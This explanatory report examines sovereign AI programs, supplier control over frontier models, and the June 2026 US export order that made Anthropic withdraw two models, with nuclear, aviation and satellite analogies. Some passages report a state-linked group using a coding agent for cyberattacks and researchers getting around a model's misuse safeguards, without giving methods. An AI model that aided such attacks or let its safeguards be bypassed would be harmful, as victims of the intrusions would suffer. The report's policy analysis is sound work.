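# Sovereign AI programs and supplier-controlled access as independent military capability

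## How states obtain frontier AI and why independent actors are counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. These models can write software, search through documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision, abilities that are also useful to armed forces and intelligence services. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data, and the operators reached it through ordinary commercial accounts (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The group therefore relied on a tool that a company in a rival country owned and could withdraw.

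Most governments are in a milder version of that position. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, call the countries whose companies make frontier models "producer states". In practice, these are the United States and China. Every other country is to some degree a "dependent state", relying on a producer state or its companies for models, chips or both.

### The layers of AI supply

Users reach a frontier model as a service, through a chat window or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests and receive answers. The service runs on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model. The chips sit in a data center, which supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion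 dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid.

Advanced chips come from very few places. American firms design most of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea manufacture them, according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that the American designer Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

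*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium and networking hardware. For each country, it records which elements domestic companies supply and which activities take place on the country's territory. These can differ sharply. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. The location of a company's headquarters or factory is not enough to show that a government controls it, and the same is true of data centers.

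States need compute both to train AI models and to run them, and the two make very different demands. Training uses a large cluster for weeks or months to adjust a model's weights until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and they cite projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027. Inference costs far less per use, so many more actors can afford to use a frontier model than to create one, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a world divided along the same line into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

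Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so more and more actors can reproduce a capability that only a few once had. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the "access effect." These actors are reproducing an older capability, though, because the leaders benefit from the same algorithms and have more chips to apply them to.

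Models also differ in who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download. Running a downloaded copy still takes substantial hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, about the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and answering requests takes additional memory.

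Open-weight models have also trailed closed ones, by a margin that depends on the task. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their results reflect the most those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

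### Ways to get a frontier model, and who can interrupt them

Almost every dependent state rents access to frontier AI. Its ministries and companies send requests to a closed model in a data center abroad and pay for the answers. The developer, the cloud company that carries the service, or a government with jurisdiction over either can end this access. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Some governments seek legal assurances of access to foreign models, one of the approaches listed in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

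A state can also host the service on its own territory while a foreign company runs it. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors a cloud inside the emirate that the American company Oracle operates on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The US government promotes similar packages through the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of US companies compete for federal support to sell bundled AI technology and infrastructure abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the customer decides how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control.

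The operator, the model's developer and the government that licenses the chips can each interrupt such a service, and they may also be able to access its data. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the US to hand over data, even when it is stored in another country.

To avoid relying on a foreign operator, a state can run an open-weight model on chips it controls, often after fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on local data. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. No one can recall weights the state has already downloaded, but the developer can decline to publish its next model, or the developer's government can forbid publication. China can do so for future versions of the Chinese models that many states treat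 as insurance against American pressure. Chip suppliers and the governments that license them can also delay replacements and expansion.

Training a model from scratch gives a state or its companies weights that no foreign developer has held. It also takes far more chips, which leaves them more exposed to the chip designer, the foundry and the licensing government. Few states use this route to aim for the frontier. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while other countries choose narrower goals, and that many government-sponsored models are smaller ones for national languages or particular industries.

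Sovereign AI usually means a government-backed effort to bring AI infrastructure, models or data under national control. CNAS counts only projects with material public investment and an explicit tie to national strategic interests, while Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree across data, compute, models and the values built into them.

### How concentrated production is

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. They take the figure from CNAS, which in turn relies on data from the research group Epoch AI. Those data describe May 2025, when, by Epoch AI's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 percent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.)

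A newer figure is somewhat lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the compute in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, compared with about 10 percent in the older data. The difference is not evidence of a trend, because the older estimate measured known clusters and the newer one follows chip shipments.

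Both estimates count compute by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which another Epoch AI estimate suggests made up roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025. For dependent states, counting by location can overstate how much compute they own. A chip in Abu Dhabi that belongs to an American cloud company adds to the Emirates' share by location, but to the American share by ownership.

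Models are at least as concentrated as chips. CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. Even the United States and China depend on other countries for chipmaking equipment or fabrication, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. No state would therefore count as independent if independence required full control of every layer of the AI supply chain.

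### How an export license works

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers export licensing under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which list controlled items by their technical characteristics. A company that wants to ship a listed item checks whether the item, destination, recipient or intended use requires a license. If so, it applies to the department, which can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the goods and for what purpose.

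The exporter must apply for the license, so a foreign government's supply may be held up in a proceeding to which it is not a party. American jurisdiction may continue after delivery, since the rules can also require a license for re-export to another country or transfer to someone else in the same country. A refusal stops the next shipment but does not turn off hardware that is already installed.

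The United States has applied export controls to more and more of the AI supply chain. In October 2022 it tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. In January 2025 it issued a rule that for the first time covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, then rescinded it in May, before the main obligations took effect. The Commerce Department can also bypass general rulemaking with an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company. The June 2026 order took that form. It covered a foreign customer's use of software running in the United States, which earlier practice had generally not treated as an export. China also has export controls.

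### The counting question

Forecasts of war and catastrophe depend on how many actors can decide for themselves to use powerful AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes nuclear deterrence as a source of stability "between a small number of states", but the same logic might not hold among many. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that as more actors become able to develop frontier AI, a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange.

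The risk of war rises with the number of actors that can independently start one. Suppose each actor with military AI has a probability *p* of starting a war with it in a given year, and the actors decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly risk is about 2 percent with two actors and about 18 percent with twenty. If a supplier can halt ten of its customers, or must consent before any of them acts, their decisions depend on the supplier's, so the formula can't count them as ten independent actors.

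The number of independent actors depends on what qualifies a state as one. If only states that produce frontier AI count, there are two. If every government that backs a sovereign AI project counts, there are dozens. CNAS (2026) found 67 countries and the European Union backing such projects by the middle of the year, although many had only one. If a commercial account with an American developer is enough, nearly every state qualifies. Research on AI and war has done little to settle the question, partly because it has looked almost entirely at conflict between great powers, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out, while most of the states whose status is in doubt are not great powers.

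It is unclear whether a state that gets its frontier AI from a supplier it does not control should count as an independent actor. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could be counted either way. It has reportedly put about 148 billion dollars into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also produced its own family of open-weight models, called Falcon, and has a framework agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt data center campus. This suggests an AI power with its own money and purposes. But the chips and much of the hardware expertise are American, and the Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return. A forecaster could just as reasonably count its AI as an extension of American capacity.

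## What makes a military capability independent of its supplier

The Emirates' AI can look Emirati or American because "independent" can mean several things. British politicians had the same problem with their nuclear force, which is made up of four British-built submarines carrying British warheads on American-made Trident missiles. In 2006 the House of Commons Defence Committee called on the Ministry of Defence to answer the argument that this force "is not truly independent," and it distinguished two kinds of independence.

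### Independence of operation and independence of acquisition

The committee wrote that France had chosen "independence of acquisition" at a significantly higher cost to its defense budget, while Britain had chosen "independence of operation" at a lower price. The ministry quoted this passage in its July 2006 reply, published as the UK government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent*.

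A state has independence of operation if it can use a capability without another party's consent. Besides the legal right to decide, the state must hold everything the use requires, such as codes, communications and trained crews, and the supplier must have no technical means of interrupting that use. A state has independence of acquisition if it can make, maintain and replace the capability without another party's help. Both kinds describe a relation to a particular supplier, and a state can have the first without the second. Britain, for example, can depend on the United States for missile maintenance without needing its permission to fire.

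The ministry's reply shows what a claim of operational independence has to cover. Only the prime minister can authorize a launch, even as part of a NATO response. The order reaches the submarine through British codes and equipment. The submarines can operate without GPS, the American satellite navigation system, and the missile does not use it because its inertial guidance system tracks the missile's own motion. The committee had also asked the ministry to clarify the force's technical dependencies on the United States, but the ministry gave much less detail on these and did not say who services the missiles.

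The UK government's December 2006 White Paper, *The Future of the United Kingdom's Nuclear Deterrent*, accepted dependence on the United States for acquisition and defended it on grounds of cost. A wholly British system would be a large investment "purely to insure against" a deep and lasting breakdown in relations with Washington, which ministers thought highly unlikely. That is a judgment about American intentions, which can change faster than Britain could develop its own missile.

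### Possession, alliance and the ability to build later

Possession is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. Britain is buying at least 12 American F-35A jets for NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots will fly them, and in a crisis the jets could carry American nuclear weapons, but those weapons would remain under US control, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026). The United States also based nuclear cruise missiles in Britain in the 1980s. Members of Parliament wanted a "dual key," but Margaret Thatcher's government updated an older understanding so that launching the missiles in war would be a "joint decision," according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Britain could not decide alone to use the American weapons under either arrangement.

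Legal title is also a poor test of independence. The National Security Archive describes Britain's Trident missiles as leased, while the UK government wrote in its White Paper that it had purchased them. Whether the missiles are leased or owned does not affect who can fire one that is already in a British submarine.

An ally can commit its forces to a common plan and keep the ability to act without it. When the UK government chose Trident in 1980, it explained in a White Paper that its Polaris missiles were committed to NATO, under plans drawn up by the alliance's supreme commander, except where Britain's supreme national interests required otherwise. London alone controlled their use, and Trident would operate on the same basis. The White Paper treats this ability to act alone as the reason for having the force, because an adversary might doubt that Washington would risk war for Europe,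 and a second center of decision makes the adversary's calculation harder.

A state that could build a capability later does not yet have it, although its ability to build one matters for long-range forecasts. Some critics of Trident proposed that Britain keep only a "dormant" nuclear capability and revive it if a threat appeared. The UK government replied that Britain would probably have too little warning to revive it in time, and that starting to do so in a crisis could look like escalation. It estimated that a replacement submarine alone would take about 17 years from the start of detailed concept work to the first patrol.

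### Four questions to ask about a supplier

Four questions bring out how much control a supplier has over a capability.

- Can the supplier stop the capability? It might switch off a service, revoke a key or recall its technicians. What counts is whether it has the means. Its present friendliness affects how likely a cut-off is, which a forecaster should estimate separately.
- Can it forbid particular uses? A supplier may allow surveillance but not targeting, or allow use in one region and block it in another. This requires some way of telling uses apart, either by contract or by technical means.
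- Can it see how the capability is used? A supplier that sees preparations can object, warn the target or cut off access before the operation begins.
- How soon does the capability decay without renewal? Spare parts run out, software ages and intelligence goes stale. Some capabilities disappear at once, and others last for decades in a reduced form.

Whether a military capability is independent of its supplier depends on how long the planned operation lasts. A state can complete the operation without its supplier if the capability remains good enough from the cut-off until the operation ends. A rented service becomes inadequate almost immediately after a cut-off. Equipment in the state's own hands may remain good enough for months or years, so the same equipment can be sufficient for a raid but not for a long war.

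Stockpiles lengthen *D* less than one might expect. Suppose a state owns *N* machines, needs *R* of them in working order, and loses half of those still working every *h* years for want of parts. Then *D* = *h* × log₂(*N*/*R*). With 80 machines, a need for 20 and a half-life of one year, the force lasts two years. Buying 80 more adds only one year. Repair skills that double the half-life add two. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

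*T* starts at the cut-off, which may come well before the first shot. A supplier that can observe preparations can therefore cut the customer off early and use up part of its endurance before the operation begins. A supplier that can't stop an operation can still punish it afterward by withholding the next generation of equipment. Fear of that may lead a government to hold back, but it doesn't give the supplier a veto, because a government that cares enough about the operation can accept the loss.

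### British Trident

The United States has no known means of stopping or restricting a British Trident launch. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) supports the ministry's position, finding that the prime minister can launch the missiles without outside input. The United States can presumably learn a good deal about the missiles' condition from servicing them, but it plays no part in transmitting the order to fire.

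Britain depends on the United States to maintain and renew its missiles. They go back there every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and Britain also buys the aeroshells for its warheads there, Chatham House reports. A paper by a former head of the Royal Navy, which Forces News summarized, says Britain also relies on the United States for testing data and satellite communications, and recommends planning for the loss of American support. By 2006 Britain had 50 of the 58 missiles it had bought, having used the others mainly in tests. It then paid about £250 million to join the American program to extend the missile's life. Without that program, the UK government expected to have trouble keeping the missiles much beyond 2020.

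Britain's reliance on the United States for missiles affects even the submarines it builds itself. The UK Parliament's *UK nuclear deterrent report published* (2009) says that Britain had to fix the size of the missile compartment in its new submarines before the United States had developed a successor to the current Trident missile. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Commons committee on public spending, warned that there was "no guarantee" the new missile would fit, although the ministry was trying to reduce that risk.

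The best-known estimate of how long Britain's nuclear force would last on its own comes from the Trident Commission. BASIC, the research group that organized the commission, describes it in *The Trident Commission* as a cross-party inquiry chaired by two former defense secretaries and a former leader of the Liberal Democrats. In July 2014 the commission concluded that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the British capability would "probably have a life expectancy measured in months rather than years," according to a *Guardian* article archived by the website News Sniffer.

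That figure deserves some caution because it is the judgment of experienced people, not a measurement. Medact's *Comments on the Trident Commission* points out that the commissioners had no classified briefings. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a maintenance cycle of several years, since the force would probably shrink gradually if servicing the missiles were the only American contribution. The commission was presumably thinking of everything else that would stop at the same time. Its report conceded that the deterrent's independence was "a hostage to American goodwill," although this did not alarm the commissioners.

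Whether a few months are enough depends on what Britain wants the force to do. The UK government's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) assumed that the force must be able to deliver a nuclear strike at short notice during a crisis. A submarine already on patrol could do that without American help, because it carries what it needs and would launch long before parts ran short. But Britain has also kept a submarine at sea continuously since 1969 to deter attack. Deterrence has no end date, so Britain depends on the United States to sustain it over decades.

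The dependence could also give Washington leverage. The UK government maintained in 2006 that the United States had never used the relationship to influence British foreign policy. The two countries extended the underlying defense agreement indefinitely in 2024, with clauses that make it hard to terminate, but Chatham House warns that Washington could ignore the agreement or threaten to. In February 2026, a defense minister again told Parliament that the deterrent was "completely operationally independent." A questioner responded by praising Charles de Gaulle's suspicion of the United States and presenting the French force as the better model, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent*. The minister and the questioner were talking about different kinds of independence, which the Defence Committee had distinguished 20 years earlier. In March 2026, the ministry confirmed that Britain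 would keep relying on missiles from the United States, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *France* (2026).

A state that runs downloaded weights on its own chips can likewise operate a model independently, though it depends on a supplier to acquire one. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker when it comes to the need for upgrades. A warhead that could destroy a city in 2006 can still do so today, whatever other countries have built since. But a model used for cyberattack or defense competes with other models, so it can lose military value even if it works exactly as before.

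### Iran's F-14s after 1979

The Shah's government ordered 80 American F-14 fighters in 1974 and had received 79 by the time of the Iranian revolution. In November 1979, after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, the Carter administration stopped shipments of military spare parts to Iran. Iraq invaded ten months later. Despite US opposition, Iran flew the F-14s throughout the war, which lasted until August 1988.

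The United States could withhold spare parts, missiles and technical help, but it could not stop aircraft that Iranian crews already had on Iranian runways, forbid particular missions or require reports on them. Iranian mechanics responded by stripping some aircraft to keep others flying, making parts themselves and buying more on the black market. The fleet shrank, but estimates of how many F-14s could fly at any one time differ too widely to say precisely by how much. The fleet outlasted the war, and some of the aircraft were still in Iran in June 2025, when Israel's military said it had struck two on the ground in Tehran.

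Iran's need for American equipment still gave Washington something to bargain with. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly arranged for Iran to receive about 2,000 American antitank missiles, along with parts for its Hawk air-defense missiles, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Two decades later, after the US Navy had retired its own F-14s, Congress barred the Pentagon from selling surplus F-14 parts for fear that they would reach Iran.

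A supplier's cut-off does not necessarily end a military capability. The US embargo on Iran began before the Iran-Iraq War, but it did not ground Iran's F-14 fleet in eight years of fighting. However, the F-14s only had to remain useful against Iraq's air force, not against the United States, which had supplied them.

AI chips resemble Iran's F-14s in that they keep working after their supplier turns hostile, and their owner can scavenge parts from failed machines. Improvising repairs is harder with chips, because hardly any country can manufacture an advanced one, whereas a machine shop can copy an aircraft's bracket or seal. The comparison also applies only to a state that possesses both the chips and the model weights. If Iran's F-14s had depended on a daily signal from the United States, they would have stopped flying in November 1979.

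### Hubs, GPS and Galileo

Many capabilities depend on such a signal, or on another service that a foreign company or government provides continuously. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states exploit this dependence. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell.

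Farrell and Newman's examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. In their account, having such a hub on its territory does not give a state the power to monitor or exclude others unless it also has laws and agencies that can compel the company running the hub.

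The chokepoint effect corresponds to the supplier's ability to stop a capability, and the panopticon effect to its ability to see how customers use it. Woodward and Rogoyski apply both to frontier AI, with the qualification that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network. A dependent state therefore needs only one adequate substitute, because a model works just as well if only one government uses it. A rival to SWIFT, by contrast, has to persuade much of the world to switch, since a payment network is of little use unless other banks join it. Building an adequate model can still be very expensive.

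GPS is a chokepoint but not much of a panopticon. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 meters, while its own forces and selected allies used a better, encrypted one. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. An ordinary GPS receiver sends nothing back, so the operator can't tell from the signal who is using it, or whether a receiver is guiding a fishing boat or a missile. The operator can degrade the signal for everyone in an area, but it can't refuse an individual request.

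European transport ministers released the money to develop a separate system, Galileo, in March 2002, and it began initial services in December 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Fear of denial was probably not the only reason, since European governments also wanted the industrial contracts and the commercial market. Still, close allies of the United States paid to duplicate a service they could use for free. Europe had the ability to build an alternative, but it still depended on GPS during the more than 14 years between the release of development money and Galileo's first services.

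Woodward and Rogoyski expect assurances to be even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. AI suppliers also have finer control than GPS operators. A company that runs a closed model receives every request its customers send, so it can see much of what they do and refuse one use while allowing another. Satellite navigation is also easier to substitute. Receivers can combine signals from several systems, and a position is equally good whichever satellites provide it, while a weaker AI model may fail at a task that a stronger one can do.

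### Starlink and American intelligence in Ukraine

Ukraine has fought since February 2022 using communications and intelligence that others can cut off. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, connected Ukrainian units and helped them control drones. Ukraine had the terminals, but could not use them without SpaceX's satellites and its permission to connect.

SpaceX used that position to restrict particular operations. In September 2022 its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had also taken steps to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones. SpaceX continued to serve the Ukrainian army while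 deciding where and for what purposes the army could use the service.

The US government went further in March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky. It paused military aid on March 3, and two days later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. The government also suspended Ukrainian accounts on its platform for commercial satellite images, as the imaging company Maxar confirmed on March 7. On March 11, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to a proposed 30-day ceasefire, the two governments announced that the United States would lift the pause.

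A pause of about a week is too short to show how Ukraine would have fared without American intelligence. Russian troops advanced quickly in Russia's Kursk region during those days, but they had already been putting pressure on Ukrainian supply lines there for weeks. Ukraine also had other sources that could replace some, but not all, of the American intelligence. France said it was continuing to share intelligence, and a Ukrainian charity had bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in 2022.

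Intelligence goes out of date faster than the supplies Iran needed for its F-14s. A warning of incoming missiles is useless an hour later, and a picture of a supply depot becomes less useful as soon as the trucks move. Ukraine could have gone a few days without new intelligence if it were only raiding targets it had already located, but not while fighting a war in its fourth year. This gave a supplier with no soldiers in the fighting a strong influence on how Ukraine conducted the war.

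Ukraine's case is the closest of these to renting a closed model. A private company or its government can interrupt the service, the company can allow some uses and block others, and access can disappear within days and return just as quickly. The comparison is weaker for a state that has the weights, because a model running on the state's own chips keeps working without new information from its developer, while a Starlink terminal cannot connect without satellites.

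## Access to models that run abroad and the US order of June 2026

A request to a rented model travels to a data center abroad along with a key that identifies the customer's account. The supplier's servers check the key, screen the request for prohibited uses, run the model and send back text. The weights stay on those servers, and the customer keeps only the answers it has received.

The supplier can therefore end access without touching anything the customer owns. It can cancel one account's key, refuse requests from a particular country or take the model off its servers, and each step takes effect with the next request. Buying through an intermediary does not prevent this. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, customers who used them through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds also lost access.

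### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. The company described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

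At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Under the export regulations, a foreign person can be an individual, a company or a government. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

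The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter, so its requirement applied at once, without the usual rulemaking. The Commerce Department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that June 12 was the first time the department had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

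Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 he exempted a list of organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organizations it could now serve as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When the requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with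 the government over when its international Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5 back, so American organizations regained the stronger model several days before any ally did.

Lutnick's final letter also says that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

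### Two accounts of the flaw

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official also justified the order by saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

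Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that night, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the demonstration the company had seen revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company said that the Commerce Department's testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

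Anthropic's account is more specific, and outsiders with access to the other models could check much of it. But the company had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and the government published no technical evidence. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party validated Amazon's findings. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use. A dependent state was in the same position whichever account is correct, because two American companies and the American government settled the matter among themselves and foreign customers learned the result when their requests failed.

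### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

American export rules cover physical goods, software and "technology," which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled design to an engineer from India in California is legally an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

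To apply these rules to a rented model, the government has to identify what is being exported. Rozenshtein considers three candidates: the weights, the model's outputs and the remote use of the model.

Model weights are the easiest thing to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on the supplier's servers when a customer sends a request. A control on weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might repair a flaw, but not to ordinary foreign customers.

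Some outputs might also count as controlled technology, such as an answer that tells a foreign user how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks. Most outputs don't, so this reasoning supports a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters can't be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted to do that.

To cut off foreign customers, the government needed to control remote use, where its legal position was weakest. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority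 over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter cited two grounds for the license requirement. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm sees some factual basis for that concern in the models' reported abilities, but says that using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in every country is unprecedented. The letter did not rely on the classification for model weights that the department created in January 2025, so abolishing that classification does not remove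 the power the government claimed in June.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

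On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers, which exclude informational materials. It also argued that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorize a step of such economic importance. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. No court has therefore decided whether the order was lawful.

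Doubts about the order's legality give dependent states little reassurance. Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated instead of suing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services there, but even a fast court would need more than 90 minutes to rule.

### How allied governments reacted

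The order made no exception for allies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that governments friendly to the United States were already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, but it does not name an allied armed force or intelligence agency that lost access. Any that used either model must have lost it on June 12 along with everyone else, though after three days none could have come to depend on the new versions. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this does not show it was still using the model when the order arrived.

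G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week, and President Emmanuel Macron met separately there with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. RUSI, a defense research institute in London, reports that the leaders did not discuss the order in their meeting with Trump and the AI companies, which produced nothing conclusive. The best-known French response came from Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister now running for president, who wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight."

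RUSI expects the episode to strengthen the case for national models in Europe and to push poorer countries toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese. European governments were already moving toward national models before June, so it is hard to tell how much the order contributed.

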